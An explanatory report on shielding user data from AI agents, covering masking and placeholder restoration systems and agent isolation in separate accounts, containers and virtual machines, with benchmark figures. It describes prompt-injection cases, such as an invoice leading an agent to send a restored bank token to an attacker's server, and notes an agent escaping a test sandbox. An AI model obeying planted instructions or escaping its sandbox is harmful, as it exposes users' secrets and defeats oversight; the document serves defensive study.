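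Choosing what to mask is difficult because models miss many private items. In the detection tests, the best models could almost always tell whether a screenshot contained anything private, but they typically found only 50% to 70% of the individual items, with lower rates on desktops than on phones. The best model correctly identified an item's risk level, its category and whether the task needed it for just 13.3% of items on phones and 1.4% on desktops. Those last figures overstate the problem for a simple mask, which can hide an address even if the detector miscategorizes it. The test also rejected boxes that overlapped the marked area too loosely, although some of them might have hidden the text. Even so, a mask that relies on a detector that misses a third of the private items would let many of them reach the provider.

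Human labels were better but still incomplete. When the researchers placed black boxes according to these labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still recover 6.6% of the private items from the masked screenshots, mostly text that the annotators had overlooked. Replacing private text with invented text of the same type can keep the screen looking natural for the agent, but in this test the model then recovered 18.8% of the private items.

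### Original files, parsed text and both together

An agent view can also leave out data unintentionally when it changes the format. Many systems convert PDFs and spreadsheets to plain text, called parsed text, so that an agent can search them quickly. The conversion may lose layout, images and formulas. In the accountant's ledger, the parsed text might contain a total of 1,250 where the spreadsheet has a formula that adds up a column. If the agent writes 1,250 back into the cell, it erases the formula, just as saving a masked account number erases the real one. The total looks correct until the accountant adds the next payment and it doesn't update.

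*StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each version helps an agent. The agent had only the original files, only parsed text, or both, with the same model, instructions and limit on tool calls each time.

The tests used two sets of tasks. OfficeQA Pro contains 133 questions whose answers are mostly in an archive of about 700 US Treasury bulletins, so an agent mainly has to find and read the right table. APEX-Agents contains tasks from consulting, investment banking and law, which often require the agent to work with many kinds of files and produce a finished document. The OfficeQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the APEX figures are average scores out of 100.

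| Test and model | Original files only | Parsed text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro, GPT-5.4 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 64.7 |
| OfficeQA Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 47.7 | 53.8 | 57.8 |
| OfficeQA Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 54.9 | 63.9 |
| APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash | 43.8 | 43.1 | 47.8 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.3 | 38.8 | 44.3 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.4 Nano | 41.1 | 32.9 | 42.1 |

Every model scored highest with both the original files and the parsed text, but some of the gains were not statistically significant. On OfficeQA Pro, all three models did significantly better with both than with the original files alone, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly better with both than with parsed text alone. On APEX-Agents, all three did significantly better with both than with parsed text alone, but their gains over the original files alone could be due to chance.

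This pattern is consistent with what the tasks required. An agent with only the original PDFs had to page through long documents to find a table, while an agent with only parsed text could find a task's instructions but couldn't run calculations on the actual spreadsheet. In one APEX task, the agent had to filter a 3,000-row workbook using a separate guide to its columns. When it had both versions, it searched the parsed text for the relevant passage and applied it to the original workbook, but when it had only the original files, it combined the filters incorrectly.

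Better access didn't prevent every failure. On 188 of the 452 APEX tasks, at least one model scored zero under all three conditions. Hua and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to problems with planning, specialist knowledge and checking, which a different view of the files doesn't fix.

Keeping two versions also creates a risk that they won't match. For example, after an agent changes a cell in a budget, a search of the parsed text may still return the old figure. The StagedWorkspace system therefore records a fingerprint of the source file for each piece of parsed text. If the file's fingerprint changes, the system labels the text as out of date until it has converted the file again. The label matters even more when a person is also editing, but these tests didn't include anyone working on the files alongside the agent.

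Masking the bank token in the parsed text would not hide it from an agent that could also read the original settings file. A local tool could work on the original and show the model only a masked result, but it would need to restore the hidden values correctly whenever the agent made a change.

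## Hiding data from the agent and restoring it for tools

Suppose the accountant also asks the agent to compare October's invoices with the payments in her bank account. The agent has to request the transactions from the bank, which only answers requests that include her token. The model doesn't have to see the token, because it can use a placeholder that a trusted program on her laptop replaces with the real token just before sending the request. The settings file keeps the original token, so the accounting program can still connect to the bank.

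### One request with a hidden bank token

The trusted program may be part of the harness or a separate component that the agent can't change. It handles a request to the bank in seven steps:

1. The agent opens the settings file to find the bank's web address. Before the harness adds the file's text to the prompt, the trusted program searches the text for sensitive values and recognises the token by its format.
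2. The program stores the token in a table on the laptop, next to the placeholder BANK_TOKEN_1.
3. The model receives the settings with BANK_TOKEN_1 in place of the token. If the same token turns up later in another file, the model sees the same placeholder.
4. The model proposes a tool call, which asks the bank for October's transactions and gives BANK_TOKEN_1 as the token.
5. The program checks that it issued this placeholder, that the address belongs to the bank, and that the request only reads transactions.
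6. The program replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request.
7. The bank's reply contains account numbers and may repeat the token, for example in an error message. The program masks these values before the harness adds the reply to the prompt.

The placeholder for a value has to stay the same throughout the task so that the model can follow that value from file to file. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) lists consistent placeholders as future work for masked screenshots.

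The model's provider receives any sensitive value that the program misses in the file or the reply. A misled agent can also send the token to a stranger if the program doesn't check the address, even though the agent never sees the token. Most published systems focus on what the provider receives.

The table is also one more copy of the accountant's secrets. Some systems pass the real value to a tool in an environment variable, which other programs in her account may be able to read. The method therefore assumes that no malicious program is already running in her account.

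### Typed paths and false secrets in SlotGuard

Xia and Park built SlotGuard mainly for agents that work with files and typed commands. It treats names that reveal sensitive information differently from secrets that grant access. In one of their examples, the path /Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf reveals the user, her company and a plan to lay off Bob. SlotGuard replaces it with REPO_ROOT_1/legal/SENSITIVE_DOC_1.pdf. The model can still see that the document is a PDF in a legal folder, so it can choose a suitable tool and write a valid path.

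Each placeholder must stay the same during a session without revealing the value behind it. SlotGuard computes an identifier u = HMAC(k, t ‖ v), where v is the value, t is its type, ‖ joins the two, and k is a secret key that changes every session. HMAC is a standard function that produces a fingerprint nobody can reproduce without the key. If the fingerprint didn't depend on a secret key, the provider could compute fingerprints of likely values, such as common names, and look for a match. Changing the key also prevents the provider from matching identifiers between sessions, although the surrounding text may still reveal that two sessions concern the same client.

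SlotGuard replaces each secret shown to the model with a false value in the same format. If the bank's tokens consist of "bk_" and 20 random characters, the model receives "bk_" and 20 other random characters. Xia and Park explain that a label such as API_KEY in place of the secret can make the model treat the secret as missing or write a command with invalid syntax. SlotGuard picks the false characters at random from those that fit the format, so in principle they reveal only the real token's format.

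However, if the agent saves a false secret to the settings file in a live folder and restoration fails, the accountant will find the error harder to recognise than if the file contained the placeholder BANK_TOKEN_1.

SlotGuard keeps a session table that links each real value to its stand-in. It also records connections between pieces of text, because a secret can reach the transcript in parts that don't look secret on their own. It finds these connections through keywords and patterns, so it can miss a paraphrase or a value that the model could work out from several clues.

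When the model proposes a tool call, SlotGuard restores a path only if the placeholder is in the session table, has the expected type and points to a location inside the allowed folder. It restores a secret only if the fake value is in the table and a local tool call needs the real one. If the model invents a token, SlotGuard treats it as ordinary text.

### SlotGuard's results

Xia and Park planted 852 secrets in 200 made-up sessions. SlotGuard left none exposed. Typed placeholders without the recorded connections left 200 (23.5%) exposed, which matches the number of secrets the researchers had split into parts. In a separate set of 9,229 file paths, SlotGuard removed all 20,814 characters the researchers had marked as sensitive.

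The 200-task test mentioned earlier compared generic labels with SlotGuard and with placeholders in the style of VibeGuard. VibeGuard is an open-source tool whose placeholders contain a category and a string of random-looking characters.

| Model | Unmasked text | Generic labels | VibeGuard-style placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
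| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

The VibeGuard-style placeholders could also be restored, so the difference between the last two columns comes mainly from what the model could see.

A second test replayed file requests from TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks. SlotGuard's success rates ranged from 87.5% to 95.0%, while generic labels scored zero. The test measured only whether the model chose the right file, and its 160 items came from just 40 file locations.

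All of these workloads were synthetic or replayed, and the researchers chose which kinds of secrets to plant. The zero therefore shows only that SlotGuard handles those kinds. It might miss other secrets on the accountant's laptop, and the provider could see any it missed. In a small test with 30 filenames, SlotGuard's fixed rules found only 40% of the sensitive ones. With a small local model it found all of them, but the reported score implies that about one in six of its detections was wrong. The local model also took about 0.74 seconds per check, while the rules alone processed a whole turn in about 14 millionths of a second.

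SlotGuard's restoration checks rejected all 64 invalid requests that Xia and Park constructed, including made-up placeholders and paths that led out of the allowed folder. SlotGuard correctly handled 23 of another 24 difficult cases, failing only on the path /root/.ssh/id_rsa, a common location for a private login key. Xia and Park did not test it against an attacker who tries to reconstruct hidden values from the remaining text.

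### Addresses on a phone screen

An agent that operates a phone sends screenshots to its provider, and the same value may look different on every screen. The accountant's client might live at "350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B, New York", while a delivery app shows "5th Ave." on one line and "Apt. 24B" on another. A table that contains only the full address would not match either line.

*Anonymization-Enhanced Privacy Protection for Mobile GUI Agents* (Lepeng Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced AbI, short for "available but invisible". According to *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026), AbI uses a detection model and format rules to find private values, then replaces each with a placeholder that shows its type. A local program restores the values in the agent's commands. AbI tolerates small errors in reading text from the screen, but one weakness is that it stores each address as a single value, so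 the agent can't ask for only the city.

PrivacyGuard, Yuan and Li's system, joins neighbouring fragments of text before it looks for private values. It records exactly where each value appears in the instruction or screenshot so that it can erase the whole value. It also stores addresses in parts. If the placeholder for a full address is ADDR#2, the agent can enter ADDR#2.CITY in a form and PrivacyGuard will fill in "New York" locally.

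To measure leaks, Yuan and Li asked two models to recover private values from the masked instructions and screenshots of invented five-turn sessions. The table gives the share of values that each model recovered at least in part.

| Language and reading model | AbI | PrivacyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| English, Qwen | 34.9% | 20.8% |
| English, Gemini | 32.7% | 21.7% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 70.2% | 12.2% |
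| Chinese, Gemini | 71.6% | 14.3% |

PrivacyGuard leaked less in every case, but the models still recovered between 12% and 22% of the values. AbI did poorly in Chinese largely because it failed to detect sensitive values. In a related test on typed Chinese text, it fully covered only 4.2% of names. The developers of a competing system ran these tests of AbI on material they created, so the results are better evidence of particular weaknesses than of AbI's general leak rate.

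Masking with restoration did little to reduce the agents' success rates on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks. Across four models, the rates were 46% to 61% without masking, 38% to 57% with AbI and 42% to 63% with PrivacyGuard. The difference between the two systems was statistically clear for only one model. Many of these tasks may not depend on a hidden value.

Yuan and Li therefore also ran ten chat tasks, three times each, that required the agent to return a hidden phone number, address or part of an address. PrivacyGuard succeeded in 17 of 30 runs with Qwen and 20 of 30 with Gemini. When limited to AbI-style reuse of exact values, it succeeded in 8 runs with Qwen and 7 with Gemini.

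Matching different forms of an address can also link it to the wrong person. If a fragment fits several stored addresses, PrivacyGuard chooses the most recent one. In 6,000 generated cases that tested this rule, it chose the wrong address 714 times (11.9%). It made no such error among 4,352 matches in the simpler five-turn sessions. If the accountant has two clients on 5th Avenue, an ambiguous match could put the wrong client's address on a letter. The model might not detect the error because it would see only ADDR#2.

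Yuan and Li also tested the system on a 2022 Xiaomi phone, where the agent completed 14 of 16 tasks. PrivacyGuard took an average of 1.38 seconds to prepare each upload, mostly to read the text on the screen. In a live environment, this adds to the delay between when the agent sees the screen and when it acts.

### Screenshots masked for each task

Placeholders work for names and numbers, but a screenshot can also reveal a face, a medical photo or an embarrassing product recommendation. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses private content that is on the screen but unrelated to the task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send a beach photo to Bob. To find the photo and the contact, the agent goes through screens that show other people's messages and the user's other pictures.

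CAPED first uses a local language model to work out which app and which person, item or date the task concerns. It then applies a default to each screen based on the type of app. It shows everything in a settings menu, covers images in a gallery, and covers both text and images in a chat list. It then uncovers items that match the task, using a vision model to check whether a picture contains what the user asked for. If the agent tries to tap a covered item, CAPED can prompt the user to choose whether to reveal it for that action.

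The researchers planted private facts in 28 phone tasks. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which facts not needed for the task could still be recovered from the screenshots. Facts about health, money or legal matters counted most. The leak scores below run from 0 to 1 and include only runs that fully completed the task.

| Protection | Leak score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 24 of 28 |
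| Names and other text replaced | 0.752 | 24 of 28 |
| CAPED without knowledge of the task | 0.028 | 9 of 28 |
| Full CAPED | 0.268 | 25 of 28 |

Replacing text barely reduced leaks, because images and the screen layout still revealed the information. Without information about the task, CAPED leaked almost no data, but it covered so much that the agent usually failed.

The full system did less well outside controlled apps. In nine tasks with Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, it lowered the leak score only from 0.433 to 0.347. On AndroidWorld, a broader set of 116 ordinary phone tasks, the agent completed 64 tasks instead of 77. CAPED also has trouble with open-ended requests. If the accountant asks for her latest receipt, the agent has to browse, so CAPED reveals more of the app. When CAPED doesn't recognise an app, it shows everything by default, which is a poor choice for an unfamiliar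 banking app.

Screen-sharing assistants that only answer questions are a simpler case, because they don't need hidden values restored. In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) propose filtering what the assistant sees, remembers and says. They tested the text filter on 480 artificial screens of the kind developers share, such as terminals and log files. It removed 91.8% of the secrets and personal details that text-recognition software could still read (889 of 968), compared with 58.1% for Microsoft's Presidio. On types of screen they had held back from development, it removed 97.4% but kept only 76.3% of the words needed for the task. The prototype doesn't capture a live screen, so the tests don't show whether it would react in time if the accountant briefly opened her password manager.

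### A hidden token sent to the wrong recipient

Masking protects the accountant's token from a provider that may store or read what it receives. The invoice with a planted instruction is a separate threat. It might tell the agent to confirm the bank connection with a "verification server" that belongs to the attacker. The model has only seen BANK_TOKEN_1, but it can put that placeholder into a request to the attacker's server. If the trusted program restores every placeholder it recognises, it becomes the confused deputy and sends the attacker the real token.

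Because of the placeholder, the model's provider never saw the token, so a test that searches the transcript for secrets would report no leak. But an attacker gains as much by getting the agent to use the placeholder as by getting it to use the token.

Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard can't stop injected instructions from sending data out. A request to the attacker's server contains a false token that is in the session table, and the tool needs the real one, just as it would for a request to the bank. Yuan and Li let the agent choose the destination, and Shen and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the threats CAPED addresses.

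Restoration therefore needs to depend on what the agent is about to do with the value. The table shows how three checks would apply to different requests.

| Proposed request | Did the program issue the placeholder? | Is the recipient the bank? | Does the request only read transactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch October's transactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use an invented placeholder at the bank | No | Yes | Yes |
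| Send the token to a "verification server" | Yes | No | No |
| Pay the attacker through the bank | Yes | Yes | No |

The program also needs a reliable record of the bank's address. If it reads the address from the settings file, the agent can replace the address there with the attacker's and pass the check. The accountant could enter the correct address once in a place the agent can't write to.

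The trusted program should restore the token as late as possible. If it puts the token into a typed command, that command can write the token to a file or encode it before sending it elsewhere. A filter that looks for the exact token would miss the encoded version. If the trusted program sends the bank request itself, the command never receives the token.

None of this helps if the agent can upload the settings file itself, so the same restrictions have to cover both the file and the placeholder.

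### AOHP's vault

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such checks into a modified version of Android. The system keeps sensitive values in a vault and gives the agent placeholders that show their type, such as a payment card or home address. Before releasing a value, AOHP checks where it came from, what the agent would do with it, where it would go, how sensitive the action is and whether the user has approved it. AOHP can then fill in the approved field directly, so the agent doesn't handle the value.

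The vault can also compare, check and combine hidden values. The accountant's agent could ask whether the account number on an invoice matches the one in her ledger and receive only the answer. If the result of an operation is itself sensitive, the agent gets another placeholder. AOHP labels sensitive data and carries the label over to copies and altered versions, so that it can check them again before they leave the phone.

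This approach suits the problem well, but the evidence for it is thin. Zhao and colleagues tested security with one payment app, which they built for the test and whose sensitive fields they labelled. AOHP passed all five checks, which included hiding card numbers from the agent and asking for consent before a payment. None of the checks involved injected instructions or an ordinary app without labels. In an unlabelled app, AOHP has to detect the sensitive fields itself and may miss some.

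The researchers also report that an OpenClaw agent completed 75.6% of the work in 30 phone tasks on AOHP and 54.4% on standard Android. They attribute the improvement to features such as simplified descriptions of the screen and access to notifications. The result shows that the whole system can be useful, but it doesn't show whether the vault works or has drawbacks.

### GAAP's permissions for each recipient

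*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma et al., 2026) presents GAAP, a system that decides whether a piece of data may go to a particular recipient. GAAP treats the model, its provider and even the user's prompt as untrusted. It stores private values under public names such as "bank token", and the model has to write a short program that uses those names.

To handle the accountant's bank request, the model's program fetches the value named "bank token" and uses it in a request. GAAP analyses the program and labels the token and anything computed from it, so an encoded token keeps its label even though it no longer looks like a token. When the program tries to contact an outside service, GAAP works out which private items the call could disclose and which parties could receive them. It allows the call only if the accountant has given permission for each of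 those items to go to each of those parties. If any of these decisions is missing, GAAP pauses the program and prompts her for one. It stores her answer for next time, unless she approves the disclosure only once.

The model's provider also counts as a recipient. The accountant may allow the provider to read the invoices but not the token. If an invoice contains an injected instruction, the model can write a program that sends the token to the attacker, but GAAP would stop the request because she has never approved sharing the token with that recipient.

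Private data can also come back from a service that received it earlier. Suppose the agent uploads a client's tax number to an online portal, downloads a summary a month later, and prepares to email it. GAAP keeps a log of past disclosures, so it treats the summary as possibly containing the tax number and asks before sending it. Descriptions of each service reduce unnecessary questions, for instance by stating that a food-delivery service never returns a customer's password. Stanley and colleagues assume that these descriptions are correct and propose that an open community write and check them.

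The evaluation of GAAP used 20 tasks with three kinds of injected instruction. One told the agent to add the user's US Social Security number to every tool call, the second to add a phone number to every email, and the third to use the Social Security number wherever a phone number belonged.

GAAP blocked every attack. Without protection, the first kind of attack succeeded in 75% of tasks, and the other two succeeded in every task where they were possible. A second model that judged each tool call still allowed 15% of the attacks that added the Social Security number. Conseca, a system in which a model writes rules for tool calls, blocked all of those. But neither stopped the substitution in any task where it was possible, about a tenth of the total. A Social Security number in place of a phone number looks harmless in an email. GAAP detected it because the label depends on where the value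 came from, not how it looks.

The protection made agents somewhat less capable. On the 20 tasks, the average success rate was 76.0% with GAAP and 81.0% without it. On AgentDojo's standard tasks, it was 64.6% with GAAP and 80.1% without it. Tasks took 13% longer on average with GAAP.

GAAP also interrupted the user 39 times over the 20 tasks, and would have done so 58 times without stored answers. The interruptions should become rarer as the user returns to the same services, but they will continue if the agent deals with new suppliers every month. The guarantee covers only disclosures that the user hasn't approved, so if the accountant hurriedly allows the token to go to the "verification server", GAAP will send it.

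### Misuse through a permitted recipient

GAAP's permissions specify a data item and a recipient, but no purpose. Once the accountant allows the token to go to her bank, an injected instruction could make the agent pay the attacker through the same service. GAAP's confidentiality guarantee still holds because the token reaches only the bank, but the accountant has lost money. Stanley and colleagues state that GAAP doesn't protect the integrity of data or systems, and suggest combining it with defences that do.

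AOHP's policy includes the purpose of an action and requires consent before a payment, but a purpose is harder to check than an address. Ordinary code can distinguish reading transactions from making a payment, because they are different operations at the bank. However, a payment to a fraudster differs from a payment to a real supplier only in the account number, so either the trusted program needs a list of approved accounts that the agent can't edit, or the accountant has to check the number herself.

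The bank can also enforce part of the token's purpose. If it offers a token that only allows reading transactions, the accountant can store that one for the agent and keep her payment token elsewhere. An attacker who got past every check on her laptop could then see her transactions but couldn't use that token to move her money.

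## Separate accounts, desktops and virtual machines for agents

Masking and restoration leave the agent in the accountant's own account, where a command that the filters miss can still reach anything she can. The agent could instead run on the same laptop in a process with fewer rights, a separate account or a second desktop. It could also run in a virtual machine or on a computer in a data centre. All of these limit what the agent can reach, whatever commands the model produces. But the accountant still wants October's ledger corrected, so she has to give the agent access to that file.

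### Five places to run an agent

The table compares typical setups, which vary with the product and its settings.

| Where the agent runs | What it can read | Screen and input | Name in the logs | What still crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own session | Everything her account may open, and whatever is on her screen | Shares her windows, keyboard focus and clipboard | Hers | Everything |
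| A restricted process in her account | Files and network addresses that a policy allows | Has no desktop of its own | Usually hers | The allowed files and addresses |
| A separate system account | Its own files, files she shares with it, and files open to every account | May still open windows on her desktop | The agent's | Shared folders, and programs installed for everyone |
| A separate desktop session | The same as a separate account | Has its own desktop, input and clipboard | The agent's | Shared folders, and programs installed for everyone |
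| A virtual or remote machine | Files that somebody copies, mounts or syncs there | Has its own desktop, if it needs one | The agent's on that machine, but often hers in online services | Mounted folders, synced files and logins |

A restricted process is the most lightweight way to isolate an agent. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends it for coding agents, which need to respond quickly, and reports that GitHub's Copilot CLI uses it to limit what model-written code can do. If the harness runs all its tools inside the process, the operating system applies the same policy to each of them. That would prevent the problem Li and colleagues found in Gemini CLI, where the command tool did not apply a check that the file tool did.

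A separate account also protects the agent and the accountant's other programs from each other. In Li and colleagues' tests, one program could read another's environment variables when both ran under the same user. Operating systems normally prevent this when the programs run under different ordinary accounts. But a separate account doesn't guarantee a separate desktop. Windows can run a program under one account and show its window on another user's desktop, where the agent and the accountant would compete for the pointer.

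A separate session removes that competition, so the agent can click through one program while the accountant types in another. According to Microsoft, it also protects against fake windows and injected keystrokes. In Xu's tests, a malicious window in the user's session intercepted the agent's clicks, but it couldn't do so from a different desktop. Separate sessions don't prevent conflicts over shared files, however. If both sessions use the same ledger, the accountant can still save a payment between the agent's read and its write.

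An agent would have to break the program that runs a virtual machine to escape it, which is generally harder than exploiting a flaw in an operating system that the agent shares with the user. Microsoft plans to offer small virtual machines for riskier work because research shows that models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Prasakis notes that sandboxes built for testing agents also failed in 2026, including one that an OpenAI agent escaped through a chain of vulnerabilities.

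Running an agent on a remote machine separates it further from the user's laptop. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents runs each agent on a cloud-hosted Windows computer, which a company can discard if an attacker takes it over.

### Whose name appears in the logs

Suppose the agent works in the accountant's user account and an invoice disappears from the October folder. A log of file activity may show her name whether she deleted the invoice, the agent did, or the sync service passed on a deletion from another device. The log may also record which program deleted the file, but a command typed by the agent can look just like one she typed.

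If an agent has its own account, anyone reading the log can distinguish its actions from the user's. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) gives this as a benefit of running Copilot Actions, an agent for Windows, under a separate account. If several agents work on the same computer, each needs its own account, since otherwise a reader of the log can't tell which agent did what.

The distinction between the agent's activity and the user's can disappear outside the laptop. If the agent signs in to the accountant's mailbox with her password, the mail service records its messages as hers. The sync service usually uses her login to upload files that the agent changed. Companies can give an agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's service for managing logins, so that other systems can recognise it. But the use of Entra to help distinguish agents' activity from people's was still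 described as coming soon in Microsoft's October 2026 announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*.

Even a log entry with the correct name doesn't show why the agent deleted the invoice. The entry would be the same whether the agent mistook the invoice for a duplicate or followed instructions in a malicious file. To find out, the accountant would also need the agent's transcript.

### The agent as a second user

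*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* (December 2025) proposes treating every agent as a user of the computer instead of as software. It points out that agents run with their user's full privileges, which people rarely share even with others they trust. Under the proposal, people would give each agent a login with limited rights and keep records of what it does, as a company does with a new employee.

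The agent's account would have explicit limits of four kinds:

- Files: the agent works in its own home folder, and the user opens other folders only when a task needs them.
- System functions: the agent never has administrator rights and can run only the commands it needs.
- Network: all traffic goes through a proxy, an intermediary program that forwards requests only to approved destinations.
- Resources: caps on processor use, memory, disk activity and bandwidth prevent a runaway agent from slowing down the user's own programs.

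Linux and other Unix systems can already enforce all of these rules. The network rule is the hardest to make without gaps, because some approved destinations can pass data on to many recipients. If the accountant approves her mail provider, an agent that follows a planted instruction can send her data to anyone with an email address.

The proposal would also change how agents operate programs. An agent that uses the screen also sees private messages and notifications, and it is hard to let it press some buttons but not others. Under the proposal, each application would offer agents some of its internal functions as direct commands, alongside the buttons it offers people. A broker, a privileged program in the operating system, would collect these commands and enforce the agent's permissions. The user could let the agent write emails but not send them by granting it only the command for drafting.

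Direct commands could also help prevent actions based on outdated information. Unlike a click, a command to change a ledger entry can include the condition that the entry is still at version 7.

### The cost of changing applications

The proposal has no prototype or measurements. It cites an experiment by Song and colleagues in which agents performed significantly better with direct commands than with screens. Agents also completed more work on AOHP, the modified version of Android, than on standard Android. This offers some support for the proposal, though AOHP changed several features at once.

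The main obstacle is that each application's developer has to choose which functions to expose, then write and maintain the interface. According to the proposal, this doesn't require a full rewrite, because the new commands can use the same internal code as the buttons. Also according to the proposal, interfaces designed for people have the advantage of working with existing systems. For example, an agent that can use a screen can operate a 15-year-old accounting program whose maker no longer exists.

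According to the proposal, developers will cooperate because separate interfaces would let them set rules for agents, and because users will move to services that agents can use. The second incentive is weaker for a small company with few customers who use agents. Some businesses may not want agents to use their services at all. The proposal mentions legal tensions between Amazon and Perplexity, and Chinese apps that restricted ByteDance's phone agent.

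The broker would also need strong protection. It would have access to every participating application, so a flaw in it could expose more than a flaw in any one application.

Some tasks need the user's own session. Suppose the accountant asks an agent why the total in an open window looks wrong. Her latest entries are unsaved, so an agent in another account would open the last saved version and might find nothing wrong. That account would also lack her browser logins. If she signs in again for the agent, she restores part of the access that the separate account was supposed to remove.

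### Agent accounts in Windows

Windows already has parts of this design. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the "agent workspace", a separate session in which each agent has its own account and permissions. As of December 2025, it was a preview feature, off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so enabled it for everyone who used the computer.

An agent in the workspace had little access to the user's profile folder, except for the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders inside it. At first, turning the feature on let agents read and write in all six. In later preview builds, Windows asked the user for consent by default. For each agent, the user could always allow access, require a prompt every time or refuse access.

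That choice applied to all six folders together, so if October's invoices were in Documents, the accountant couldn't use it to share them without also sharing her pictures. The agent could also open folders available to every account and use any program installed for all users.

Microsoft listed a known issue in which Windows treated the agent as a second person using the PC. People who tried to shut down their computer during an active Copilot conversation could get a warning that someone else was still using it and might lose unsaved work.

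In June 2026, Microsoft released an early preview of a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer or administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations an agent may use. Windows enforces the policy, and the agent can't change it.

Microsoft warned on the project's code page that some policies in the preview were too permissive and that nobody should treat them as security boundaries yet. On Windows, a policy could list paths an agent was allowed to read or change, but not paths it was forbidden to open, so if the accountant had allowed access to October's folder, that would have included the settings file.

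MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes MXC's four types of container. Process containers are the lightest. Session containers give the agent its own account, desktop and clipboard. A third type runs Linux tools, and the fourth, small virtual machines, is still experimental.

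Process containers on Windows can also help developers work out which files an agent will need. A learning mode blocks forbidden operations and records them, so the developer can see what is missing from the policy. A permissive mode records the same operations but allows them. This shows more of what the agent needs, but the policy offers no protection while the mode is on, so it is better suited to sample data than to a live ledger.

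Anthropic's Cowork runs the agent's code on Anthropic's servers, so faulty code that the agent writes for a calculation is less likely to damage the user's laptop. But when the agent operates applications on the screen, it does so in the user's own session.

### SideKernel's virtual machine

SideKernel, the system for coding agents on Apple computers, is designed for an agent that may become hostile through injected text or its own errors. Prasakis therefore assumes that the agent has full control inside its virtual machine and tries to protect everything outside it.

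Claude Code, the agent that SideKernel supports, has to log in to Anthropic's model service. A proxy on the Mac adds the login credentials to each request after it leaves the virtual machine, so the agent can use the credentials without being able to copy them. If the user first signs in inside the virtual machine, SideKernel moves the credentials out of it and into the Mac's password store.

The agent can ask for a file outside the shared folder, but the user has to approve the request on the Mac. An on/off network setting can block all outside traffic except to Anthropic's service. It doesn't let the user permit other individual sites, so an agent that needs to reach the accountant's bank would need access to the whole internet.

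Prasakis's evaluation consists of 23 tests of whether a sandbox has a built-in way to do a task such as pasting an image or forwarding a network port. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other products passed 12. Prasakis built SideKernel, designed the tests and scored the results, using fixed criteria to reduce bias. The scores compare features and provide little evidence about security. Prasakis did not measure SideKernel's effect on speed or memory use, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

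One of the failures matters for anyone who edits files alongside an agent. Operating systems can notify a program when a file changes, but when Prasakis edited a file on the Mac in the test, a program in the virtual machine received no notification in any of the five sandboxes. A harness that relied on these notifications would miss the accountant's edits, although one that compares file versions before writing could still detect them.

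SideKernel also runs Linux in its virtual machine, so an agent can't use it to test a native Mac application. The accountant would have the same problem if her accounting program ran only on a Mac.

### Why many users run no sandbox

In Prasakis's survey, the 35 people who had never used a sandbox could choose several reasons for not using one. Most had never considered it, 11 didn't know of any good options, and only four had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. Among the seven people who had stopped using one, six said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

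These answers suggest that making sandboxes easier to use would mainly help people who already want them. Isolation probably has to be on by default to protect people who have never thought about it.

The survey gives only rough estimates. The sample wasn't random, and Prasakis wrote most of the answer options in advance, which may have steered people towards them. Even if the 68 respondents had been a random sample, the 38.2% who were using a sandbox would be consistent with a true share of about 28% to 50%.

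The result also depends on what counts as a sandbox. Seven of the 35 people who had "never" used one said the sandbox built into their coding agent was enough. If all seven had it switched on, the share of users with some isolation would rise from 38% to 49%.

### Folders, logins and clipboards that cross the boundary

A sandbox needs some connection to the user's work, and each connection can bring back a risk that the sandbox removed. If a folder on the user's laptop is mounted in the sandbox, as in SideKernel, the agent works on the real files, so an invoice it deletes is also deleted from the laptop.

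An attack can also escape the virtual machine through a mounted folder. Suppose a malicious file leads a coding agent to add a command to a project's test script in that folder. The command can do limited damage while the agent runs it inside the virtual machine. If the developer later runs the same script directly on the Mac, the command runs with the developer's full permissions.

A sandboxed agent can still reach outside accounts that it is logged in to. SideKernel's proxy prevents the agent from stealing the login for its model service, but that login would give an attacker little access to the user's private information. By contrast, an agent signed in to the accountant's mailbox can leak her email just as easily from a data centre as from her laptop.

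A shared clipboard can carry a password from the accountant's password manager into the agent's machine. It can also carry a harmful command from the agent's session to the laptop, where she might paste it into a command window. Windows session containers keep the two clipboards separate. SideKernel connects them because its users want to copy text and paste screenshots. It was the only one of the five sandboxes to pass both clipboard tests.

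Synced storage lets an agent's changes reach the user's other devices. Many people use OneDrive or iCloud to sync their Desktop and Documents folders, which are among the six folders that Windows agents could request access to. If an agent deletes an invoice from one of these folders, the sync service may also delete it from the other devices, even though the agent has its own account. An agent on a remote machine connected to the same storage poses the same risk.

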